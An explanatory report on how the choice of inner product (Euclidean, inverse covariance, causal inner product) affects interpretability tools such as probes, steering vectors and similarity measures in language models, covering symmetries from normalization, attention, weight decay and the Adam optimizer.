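# The inner products that alignment tools assume, and how the choice changes their results

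## What an inner product adds to a space of activations

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. Interpretability researchers study the numbers in between, called activations, and treat each intermediate state as a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much of what they report is geometric, such as that two concepts point in similar directions or that an input lies unusually far from the others. These claims depend on an inner product, the rule that defines length and angle. Most tools use the Euclidean inner product, familiar from school geometry, usually as an unstated default. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) observes that Euclidean inner products underlie common measures of activation distance, feature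 importance and steering, even though nothing in a model's predictions singles out one coordinate system for its activations.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as carrying a running vector, the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector a network holds at one layer and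 one position while it processes an input. In this report, it means the residual stream vector unless otherwise noted.

At the top of the stack the model converts the last activation into a prediction. It stores one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary. Write h for the final activation and γ_y for the unembedding vector of token y. The dot product hᵀγ_y (multiply matching entries, then add) is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

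P(y) = exp(hᵀγ_y) / Σ_z exp(hᵀγ_z)

If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, it is about 2.7 times as probable. Real models rescale the activation just before computing the logits, which simplified accounts usually leave out.

### What a bare vector space allows

If we assume only that activations form a vector space, we can add them and multiply them by numbers. This is enough to average the activations from a thousand true statements, average those from a thousand false ones, and subtract one average from the other. It is also enough to define the span of a set of vectors (everything reachable by adding and scaling them), the dimension of that span, and any linear readout, which is a function that takes an activation and returns a weighted sum of its entries.

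Without additional structure, a space of activations has no defined lengths or angles, so we can't say whether two directions are perpendicular or which of two activations is closer to a third. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that measuring similarity and projecting onto a direction, both common operations in interpretability research, require an inner product. The table below draws on *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), which examines what structure common quantities need.

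| Structure required | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Vector space only | sums, means, differences of means, span, exact rank, the value of a linear readout |
| Inner product, up to an overall scale | angle, cosine, orthogonality, orthogonal projection, nearest neighbor, leading principal components |
| Inner product with a fixed scale | length, distance, size of an intervention, reconstruction error |

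Methods that look interchangeable can fall on different sides of the boundary between the first two rows. Two popular ways to extract a direction from activations are to subtract one class mean from another and to run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. Yao and colleagues note that the difference of means requires no inner product, whereas PCA does, because comparing variance along different directions requires a common unit of length.

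### Defining an inner product with a matrix

An inner product on a d-dimensional space amounts to a choice of a symmetric d-by-d matrix G. The inner product of u and v is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀGv

G must be positive definite, which means that uᵀGu is greater than zero for every vector u other than zero. The rest of the geometry follows:

- The length of u is the square root of uᵀGu, and the distance between two points is the length of their difference.
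- The cosine of the angle between u and v is uᵀGv divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors are orthogonal when uᵀGv = 0.
- The orthogonal projection of h onto v is the multiple of v with coefficient (vᵀGh)/(vᵀGv).

Setting G to the identity matrix gives the dot product and Euclidean geometry. Multiplying G by a positive constant rescales every length but does not change angles, projections or the ranking of neighbors. This explains the split between the second and third rows of the table.

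The identity matrix is one of many matrices that can define an inner product. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, activations have 4,096 entries, so the symmetric matrix that defines an inner product on them has about 8.4 million free entries. Using the Euclidean inner product fixes all of them. Some recent work uses a different matrix, such as *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which compares learned directions using a matrix derived from the model's own activations. It argues that the Euclidean product does not fully capture the geometry those activations induce.

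### Displacements and readouts

Software stores both displacements and readouts as lists of d numbers. A displacement is a vector that one can add to an activation, such as a difference of class means. A readout is a linear function that turns an activation into a number, such as the weights of a trained classifier. The two transform differently when the coordinates change.

Suppose someone replaces every activation h by Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjusts the later weights to compensate, so that the model's outputs stay the same. A displacement v is a difference between two activations, so it becomes Av. A readout w has to keep returning the same number for the same input, and it does so only if it becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A:

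(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh

The matrix A = diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate. The displacement (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while the readout (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), so two arrays that matched before the change now point in different directions. If A is a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A and the two laws agree, so a researcher who considers only rotations will not notice the difference.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) works out the consequence for a vector added to activations to steer a model. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the compensated layer multiplies by WA⁻¹. Adding αAv to Ah then gives WA⁻¹(Ah + αAv) = W(h + αv), which is what the original layer computes when αv is added to h. The steering vectors v and Av therefore have the same effect, even though they can be very different.

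The logit formula also uses no inner product on the activation space. It applies a readout, the unembedding vector γ_y, to an activation h. No G is involved, although the formula multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, as a Euclidean inner product does. If activations become Ah and unembedding vectors become A⁻ᵀγ_y, every logit stays the same, but the dot product between two activations, or between two unembedding vectors, can change.

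Converting a readout into a displacement, or the reverse, requires an inner product. Since ⟨v, h⟩ = vᵀGh = (Gv)ᵀh, the displacement v corresponds to the readout Gv. The readout w corresponds to the displacement G⁻¹w, which is the direction that raises the readout fastest per unit of length as measured by G. If G is the identity, the readout (1, 1) becomes the displacement (1, 1), and the conversion is easy to miss because the numbers stay the same. If G = diag(1/9, 1), it becomes (9, 1), which lies almost along the first axis. Yao and colleagues prove that this dependence on G is unavoidable, because in two or more dimensions the only conversion from readouts to displacements that respects every invertible change of coordinates sends everything to zero. A researcher who trains a classifier and then adds its weights to the activations has therefore chosen a G, even if the write-up doesn't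 mention it.

When a change of coordinates takes each vector v to Av, the conversion carries over only if G also changes, to A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹. All lengths and angles then stay the same, because (Au)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹)(Av) = uᵀGv. Using the identity for G both before and after the change breaks this rule unless A is a rotation or reflection.

### Covariance, whitening and Mahalanobis distance

The data supply one candidate for G. If μ is the mean of many activations h from one layer, the covariance matrix Σ is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over those activations. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much pairs of coordinates vary together. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, an explainer for interpretability researchers, describes the covariance as an ellipsoid, the shape a round cloud of points must be stretched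 into to match the activations.

Whitening undoes the stretch with a linear change of coordinates z = Wh that makes the covariance of z the identity, so every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Standardizing only divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation, which leaves correlations in place. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that W must satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, and that infinitely many matrices do, each differing from the others by a rotation (possibly with a reflection). PCA whitening rotates the data onto their principal components and then rescales. ZCA whitening uses W = Σ^(−1/2), which of all the options keeps the new vectors closest to the old ones. The choice of W doesn't affect lengths or angles, because (Wu)ᵀ(Wv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v for all of these matrices. Whitening and then using the dot product is therefore equivalent to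 keeping the original coordinates and setting G = Σ⁻¹.

This inner product gives the Mahalanobis distance. The distance from a point h to the mean μ is the square root of (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), which generalizes the number of standard deviations from the mean. The matrix Σ⁻¹ also obeys the transformation law for G. Under h → Ah, the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, whose inverse is A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹, so recomputing Σ in the new coordinates leaves the distances unchanged.

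A small example shows how much the choice of inner product can matter. Let u = (3, 1) and v = (3, −1), and let the activations have covariance diag(9, 1), so that the first coordinate typically varies by 3 and the second by 1.

| | G = identity | G = Σ⁻¹ = diag(1/9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| uᵀGv | 9 − 1 = 8 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Length of u and of v | √10 | √2 |
| Cosine | 0.8 | 0 |

Consider the displacements u = (3, 1) and v = (3, −1) in a space whose coordinates have standard deviations 3 and 1. Under the identity, they are about 37 degrees apart. Under the inverse covariance, they are orthogonal, because each component is one standard deviation long and the agreement on the first coordinate cancels the disagreement on the second. Both results are correct, since the two inner products measure similarity in different units. A tool that removes from u its projection onto v leaves (0.6, 1.8) under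 the identity and leaves u unchanged under the inverse covariance.

If the same two arrays are readouts, the natural comparison uses Σ itself, because wᵀΣw′ is the covariance between the values of two readouts w and w′ across the data. For (3, 1) and (3, −1), the covariance is 80 and each readout has variance 82, so the correlation is 0.98. The similarity between the two arrays is therefore 0.8, 0 or 0.98, depending on the geometry and on what kind of object they are.

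Whitening requires a choice of which vectors to use to estimate the covariance Σ. Feucht points out that LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from activations, and ROME, a method for editing a stored fact, both use internal vectors gathered over many inputs, while Park and colleagues use the unembedding vectors for their causal inner product, which aims to make independently variable concepts orthogonal. (The Fisher metric measures a change in an activation by the change it makes in the predicted distribution, rather than starting from a covariance.) Σ has no inverse if the sample contains fewer activations than dimensions, and where the variance along a direction is tiny, whitening amplifies everything along it, including noise. A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity to Σ before inverting, which moves the resulting inner product slightly back toward the Euclidean one.

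### Anisotropy

Activations are anisotropic, meaning that their variance differs greatly from one direction to another. If it were equal in all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity and whitening would change no angles. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that in six open models with roughly 5,000 dimensions, 30 principal components account for 40 to 90 percent of the variance. The prompts taught tasks by example and were probably less varied than ordinary text, so the variance may be less concentrated elsewhere, but it would have to be far less concentrated for the identity and Σ⁻¹ to give similar angles.

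Many papers use "anisotropy" for a related fact, that activations lie in a narrow cone around a shared mean. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the observation to Mu and Viswanath (2018), who found that word vectors share a dominant mean direction and a few top components that reflect word frequency more than meaning. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between randomly chosen activations at the layers it compared, so a cosine of 0.9 between two activations there is little evidence that they have anything in common.

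Subtracting the mean corrects for the cone. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once a mean of (10, 0) is subtracted. Subtracting the mean does not correct for unequal variance, since u and v in the example above are already displacements and still have a cosine of 0.8. A few very large coordinates can also distort a cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares the direction associated with safety in a base model's activations with the corresponding direction in a successor's. In one case, the cosines without rescaling ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on how the data were split, because a handful of such coordinates dominated the result, and the paper does not interpret these cosines.

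### Five families of tools

Interpretability work uses inner products mainly in five kinds of tool. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys most of them in detail.

- A linear probe is a readout that researchers train on labelled activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true.
- A steering vector is a displacement that researchers add to activations while the model runs, in order to change its behavior.
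- Activation patching swaps an activation from one run of the model into another run and measures how the output changes.
- Similarity measures score how alike two sets of activations are, for instance those of two models on the same inputs.
- A feature dictionary, usually the product of a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection.

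## What training and architecture leave undetermined

If training singled out one inner product, it would be the obvious choice for all five kinds of tool. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions, so it can single out an inner product only if the predictions depend on one. The predictions do not depend on one at the last step of a language model. In earlier layers, whether training singles one out depends on the architecture and on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.

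### The softmax layer

Park and colleagues start from the compensated change of coordinates that leaves every logit the same, and add a fixed shift β. If every unembedding vector γ_y becomes Aγ_y + β and every final activation h becomes A⁻ᵀh, the logit of token y becomes

(A⁻ᵀh)ᵀ(Aγ_y + β) = hᵀγ_y + hᵀA⁻¹β

The extra term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions. But the angles change. With A = diag(3, 1), the orthogonal differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) between unembedding vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8.

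This formula describes only the vector that the unembedding step multiplies. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn against using results built on the formula to justify claims about intermediate layers, where most interpretability work takes place.

### A hidden layer followed by a linear map

The same compensation works for a hidden vector h that feeds a linear map W, since replacing h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible D. As with whitening, measuring Euclidean angles after the change is the same as measuring angles in the old coordinates with G = DᵀD. Every inner product has this form for some D.

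In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured how changing the basis of the hidden space affects cosine similarity in two small image classifiers. One was a two-layer network trained on Digits, a dataset of handwritten numerals. The other was a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, where it reached 68 percent accuracy. Cain multiplied each network's hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the final classifier's weights by the inverse. Both networks made the same predictions, and their logits changed only by rounding error, around 10⁻⁵. The cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.133 on average for Digits and by 0.050 for CIFAR-10.

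Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbors before and after the change. The mean Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared neighbors divided by the number that appear in either list, was about 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap share more than eight entries, so about one in six neighbors changed, not the roughly 28 percent that Cain reports.

The distortion grows with the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. When the condition number is 1, D is a rotation, possibly with a uniform rescaling, and no cosine changes. When it was 20, the CIFAR-10 cosines moved by 0.08 on average and 37 percent of inputs got a different nearest neighbor. Whitening can be a stronger change. The variances of the Digits activations along their principal directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so the whitening matrix has a condition number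 of about 49.

These experiments show how much the geometry can change while predictions stay fixed. They don't measure how much it varies among networks that training would produce, because Cain chose the matrices. Not every such D corresponds to a different setting of the same network's weights. If an elementwise nonlinearity produces h, adjusting the earlier weights cannot turn h into Dh for a general D, so D has to be an extra step. Cain also names residual connections and normalization, both of which matter in a transformer, as further structure that the experiments left out.

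### Normalization and the residual stream

Residual connections alone do not restrict the choice of basis for the residual stream. An appendix to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a paper on recovering the weights of commercial models through their public interfaces, proves this for transformers without normalization. If we multiply all the weights that write to the stream by an invertible matrix S, and compensate with S⁻¹ in all the weights that read from it, including the unembedding, each layer adds S times what it added before. The stream at every depth is then S times its old value, and the logits stay the same.

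Normalization sharply narrows this freedom. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides each layer's input by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale. Up to constants, the division is n(x) = x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length. If U is a rotation or reflection, then ‖Ux‖ = ‖x‖, so n(Ux) = U n(x) and the next layer can undo U as before. If S stretches some directions more than others, the ratio of ‖Sx‖ to ‖x‖ varies between inputs, and no fixed weight matrix can correct for it.

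Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that rotating the residual stream does not change the output of an RMSNorm transformer. They use this result to compress models, rotating the activations onto their principal components and then deleting the coordinates that vary least. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. *KroQuant* (2026) reports that, in a test with a random rotation of 64-dimensional vectors, rotating before or after RMSNorm gave the same result to within 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, while the results for LayerNorm differed by as much as 0.92. Ashkboos and colleagues move LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the preceding weights, which leaves an RMSNorm model that can be rotated without changing its output.

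All layers must share one rotation, because the residual stream passes from layer to layer without being multiplied by a matrix. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that giving each layer its own rotation would require adding a rotation matrix to every skip connection, and standard models don't have these matrices.

For 4,096-dimensional activations, an invertible matrix has about 16.8 million free parameters, and a rotation has about 8.4 million. The other 8.4 million define G. Normalization thus removes nearly all of the freedom that would change the inner product, leaving only the overall scale. Doubling the starting vectors and all the writing weights doubles every activation, and RMSNorm divides the factor out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. These equivalent versions of a model have the same Euclidean angles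 in the residual stream, but the lengths can differ.

This is good evidence for the Euclidean default, since the architecture computes a Euclidean length at every layer. But the model uses that length only to divide an activation by a single number, and it never computes the angle between two activations in the stream. Rotational symmetry also does not favor the identity over the inverse covariance, which rotates with the activations and so gives equally consistent angles. Cosines between vectors recorded after the learned scales are no longer fixed, because doubling one scale and halving the weights that read that coordinate can change them without changing anything downstream.

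### Queries, keys and values

An attention head computes a score for how much one position in the text draws on another. It multiplies the residual stream at the first position by one matrix to get a query q, and at the second position by another matrix to get a key k. The score is qᵀk. Replacing q with Λq and k with Λ⁻ᵀk, for any invertible matrix Λ, leaves the score unchanged. The head's values, which carry the information it copies, can be transformed in a similar way if the matrix that writes them back into the stream is changed to compensate. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) state that, for all but a negligible set of weights, these changes and reordering the heads are the only ones that preserve a basic attention layer's function.

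Rotary position encoding (RoPE), now widely used, reduces the freedom in the queries and keys. It groups a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, so Λ must commute with all of those rotations. Tran and colleagues show that Λ can then only rotate and rescale each pair separately. With 128 coordinates per head, that leaves 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. Many models also let several heads share one set of keys. For a layer with 32 such heads in 8 groups, the formulas in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) give 1,024 undetermined query and key parameters, compared with 524,288 in a basic layer. RoPE is not applied to the values, so they keep their full freedom.

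Even 128 numbers are enough to make angles between keys unreliable, because each pair of coordinates can stretch by its own factor. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by using cosines between stored keys to decide which to discard. Two versions of a model that compute the same function can discard different tokens under this rule. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring distance between keys with the queries that will read them:

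d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over actual queries

This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Under Λ, Ω becomes ΛΩΛᵀ, and the change in the keys exactly cancels the change in Ω. Attention therefore gives an inner product for keys, which equals the Euclidean one, up to scale, only if the queries are equally spread in all directions.

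### The case from weight decay

Equivalent weights have the same loss, but training can still favor some over others. Most training runs use weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which can differ between equivalent versions. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, only the product ab affects the output. The weights a = 10 and b = 0.1 give the same output as a = b = 1, but their squares sum to 100.01 instead of 2.

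*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) proves the matrix version. A linear autoencoder compresses its input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another. Without a penalty, any invertible change of the compressed coordinates leaves the loss the same. With a squared penalty on both matrices, only rotations and reflections leave it the same, and the two matrices are transposes of each other at every point where training could come to rest. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same narrowing, from invertible maps to rotations, in linear networks with many layers.

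The transpose result bears on how to convert between readouts and displacements. Each column of the first matrix is the displacement that one input coordinate writes in the compressed space, and the matching row of the second matrix is the readout that recovers that coordinate. If the matrices are transposes of each other, each coordinate's displacement and readout are the same list of numbers, which is the conversion that G = identity gives. In such a network, a researcher who reused a readout's weights as a displacement would get the same displacement that the network writes for that coordinate.

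Gradient descent favors the same balance. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) cites earlier results that for a product of two matrices UVᵀ, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference UᵀU − VᵀV constant. If both matrices start near zero, the difference stays near zero, so the factors stay balanced without any penalty. The case for the Euclidean default is therefore that normalization, gradient descent and weight decay all use the Euclidean product of the model's own coordinates, so the trained weights should reflect it.

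I would expect some of this to survive in large models, but the proofs are for linear networks.

### Adam and privileged coordinates

The argument from gradient descent also has a practical problem, because most language models are trained with Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Singh shows that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect how Adam trains, but rotating them can. Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length. Adam behaves more like a method that measures a step's length by its largest coordinate, and no inner product defines length that way.

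To test the consequences, Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function, though one had its queries and keys rotated within each head. Each pair was trained on the same data in the same order. Under ordinary gradient descent, the two models stayed equivalent to within rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent in relative size, so a rotation that has no effect on the loss had changed what the model learned. The task was addition modulo 47, which is far simpler than language, but Singh also saw the initial divergence at the width of GPT-2 small.

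Adam may also leave traces in the residual stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model in which 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates at a typical layer took extreme values. If no coordinate were special, the entries of an activation should look roughly like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. Replacing LayerNorm with a rotation-invariant version did not remove the extreme values. Rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss, so the finished model did not depend on its special coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but did not test another optimizer.

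Two later experiments compared optimizers. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of GPT-2 and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, a related optimizer, and about 3 with plain gradient descent. The gradient descent model also predicted text worst, so the difference in kurtosis may partly reflect model quality. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, controlled for this by training a 12-million-parameter model to the same loss with Adam and with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps. Excess kurtosis, which subtracts the normal value of 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Kaul and colleagues also built a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them, and it removed the outliers without reducing performance.

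*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 significantly worse after a rotation of the parameter space. The rotation shuffled and mixed all the model's parameters, including weights from unrelated layers. Adam evidently benefits from some of the structure this destroys, but the result doesn't show that the residual stream needs special coordinates.

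Special coordinates don't support choosing the Euclidean inner product, because its matrix, the identity, is the same in every rotated frame. If anything, they count against it in practice, since they can distort Euclidean cosines. The problem may be smaller in some newer models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, a large open model, was trained with a version of Muon, an optimizer that adjusts whole weight matrices at once and passes Singh's test for rotations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as further examples. The embeddings are usually still trained with Adam, so these models may have some special coordinates too. Findings from models trained entirely with Adam need to be checked in these newer models.

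### Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

The allowed changes of coordinates differ from place to place, so it is useful to know which ones leave each measurement unchanged. Yao and colleagues sort common quantities by the largest of three families of changes that leaves them unchanged. An affine change sends h to Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. A similarity restricts A to combinations of rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. An isometry also excludes rescaling.

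| Largest family of changes | Quantities that survive it | Where a transformer has this freedom (apart from the shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | exact rank of centered activations, dimension in which two subspaces overlap, canonical correlations (CCA) | values; queries and keys without RoPE |
| Similarity | cosine between two directions, angles between subspaces, nearest-neighbor agreement, effective rank, linear CKA | residual stream with RMSNorm |
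| Isometry | distance, size of an intervention, reconstruction error of a feature dictionary | residual stream with RMSNorm, if its small constant counts |

CCA and CKA are scores for comparing two sets of activations. Effective rank measures how many directions carry most of the variance, unlike exact rank, which counts every direction with any variance. Queries and keys with RoPE fall between the first two rows, since their coordinates can still be scaled by different amounts.

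Yao and colleagues use the architecture to set a minimum requirement. If a quantity differs between two settings of the weights that compute the same function, it is not a property of that function. A claim about angles between keys fails this test, while the same claim about directions in the residual stream passes. Researchers can go beyond this minimum, and a result is stronger if it holds under a larger family of changes.

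Most analyses combine several operations, and the operation that is unaffected by the fewest changes to the activation space usually determines which changes leave the whole analysis unaffected. For a difference of class means, these are affine changes. Comparing that difference with another direction by cosine narrows them to similarities, and adding it to activations at a fixed length narrows them to isometries. The order of operations can also matter. Shifting the activations can change a cosine, but subtracting the mean first prevents this.

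### The objection that we have only one model

Training returns one set of weights, not a family of equivalent models, so the cosine between two directions is a fact about that trained model, even if it would differ in an equivalent one. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the cosine describes those weights and the procedure that produced them. They say that any more general claim must be shown to hold across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do.

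How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to detect deception in one deployed model can test a tool on that model and doesn't need the same cosines to recur in other models. But a claim that language models in general keep two concepts at right angles needs evidence from repeated training runs, and Singh's paired models show that even an invisible difference at the start of training can lead to different weights at the end.

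The objection also leaves the choice of G open. It settles only which coordinates to use, because the model comes with a particular set. The two displacements in the earlier whitening example have a cosine of 0.8 under the identity and 0 under the inverse covariance. Both values are correct for the same model and data, and the weights alone don't determine which one to use.

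## The causal inner product and the dispute over whitening

Neither the training objective nor the trained weights determine an inner product at the final layer, so choosing one requires a further principle. Park and colleagues require the directions for independent concepts to be orthogonal. Language and gender, for example, are independent because a model can switch its output from English to French without changing whether the text is about a man or a woman. An inner product that meets this requirement is a causal inner product. In practice, they obtain it by whitening the unembedding vectors. Critics reply that whitening makes almost any two directions nearly orthogonal, whatever the directions mean.

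### Concepts as word pairs

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a factor that the context influences and that influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values and identify each one with pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The concept male⇒female corresponds to (man, woman), (king, queen) and so on, and the arrow fixes the sign of the direction. These pairs are counterfactual because "queen" is what the output "king" would have been if the concept had taken its other value.

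Two concepts are causally separable if all combinations of their values are possible. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover the four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because the output can't be in both French and Russian.

### A readout and a displacement for each concept

If male⇒female has a linear representation, the difference γ_queen − γ_king points in the same direction as γ_woman − γ_man. Call this shared direction r_W. It works as a readout on the final activation h, because the total in the softmax cancels when one probability is divided by another:

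log [P(queen) / P(king)] = hᵀ(γ_queen − γ_king) = α hᵀr_W

Here α is a positive number that depends on the word pair. A probe trained on text can differ from r_W. If French text were mostly about men, the probe could learn that correlation, whereas r_W comes from word pairs that hold the language fixed.

Changing the concept takes a displacement. The contexts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," lead to different expectations about the sex of the next word's referent but the same expectations about its language. Let v_W be the direction that the differences between such pairs of final activations share. Park and colleagues prove that v_W satisfies two conditions:

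v_Wᵀr_W > 0, and v_Wᵀr_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is separable from W

Adding a multiple of v_W to h therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves those of "roi" over "king" alone.

The lists of numbers r_W and v_W can differ. Suppose r_W = (1, 0) and r_Z = (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the readouts for both W and Z by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the readout for W by 1 and leaves the readout for Z unchanged.

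### How a causal inner product connects them

Let M be the matrix of a causal inner product on the unembedding space, so that r_WᵀMr_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are separable. The vector Mr_W then meets both conditions for a displacement. Its product with r_W is positive because M is positive definite, and its product with every separable r_Z is zero. If d − 1 concepts separable from W have directions that form a basis together with r_W, the solutions to the zero-product equations form a single line, so v_W must be a positive multiple of Mr_W.

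In the two-dimensional example, the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) makes r_W and r_Z orthogonal. It maps (1, 0) to (1, −1), the displacement that leaves Z unchanged.

This is the same conversion from readouts to displacements, with G = M⁻¹ as the inner product on activations. It is useful because contexts that isolate one concept are hard to find, and M turns a direction estimated from word pairs, which are plentiful, into a steering vector.

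### Deriving the inverse covariance

In principle, one could estimate many concept directions and solve for the matrix that makes all the separable pairs orthogonal, but this would take far too many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that when W and Z are separable, v_Wᵀγ and v_Zᵀγ are uncorrelated over words drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. They reason that learning that such a word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. However, separable concepts may well be correlated in ordinary text, where some words are far more common than others.

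Let Σ_γ be the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Take d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis, scale each so that r_WᵀMr_W = 1, and make them the columns of a matrix B. The derivation then has three steps:

- Orthogonality and the choice of scale give BᵀMB = I, so M⁻¹ = BBᵀ.
- The displacements are the columns of MB. Since their values are uncorrelated over random words, BᵀMΣ_γMB = D⁻¹ for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries.
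- Substituting M = B⁻ᵀB⁻¹ gives Σ_γ = BD⁻¹Bᵀ.

If D is the identity, Σ_γ = BBᵀ = M⁻¹, and therefore M = Σ_γ⁻¹.

Setting D to the identity is a convention. A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, and orthogonality among d concepts fixes d(d−1)/2 of them. The remaining d are the entries of D, which Park and colleagues acknowledge they have no principle for choosing. Using the identity measures each concept in units of its own standard deviation over the vocabulary. It also eliminates B, so M depends only on the unembedding matrix and can be computed without a list of concepts.

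The convention can change results. If two separable concepts lie along the axes in the earlier whitening example, every diagonal M with positive entries is a causal inner product. The identity and the inverse covariance therefore both qualify, but they gave very different cosines for the same two vectors.

On the activation side, G = M⁻¹ = Σ_γ. The squared length of a displacement v is vᵀΣ_γv, the variance across the vocabulary of the logit changes that v produces. The Fisher metric weights tokens by their predicted probability instead of equally. Unlike the Euclidean product, the causal inner product and others built from a covariance stay the same under any reparameterization of the activations and unembeddings that leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

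### Experiments on LLaMA-2-7B

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 4,096-dimensional representations and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Twenty-two concepts came from a standard collection of word analogies, four were language pairs such as English⇒French, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and they estimated its direction by averaging the differences between the vectors of the paired words.

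They tested whether a concept has a direction by projecting each counterfactual pair's difference onto the average difference of the concept's other pairs. They compared the results with those for 100,000 random pairs of words. The counterfactual pairs aligned with their concept's direction much better than the random pairs, except for thing⇒part, which has pairs like (bus, seats). That concept seems to have no linear representation.

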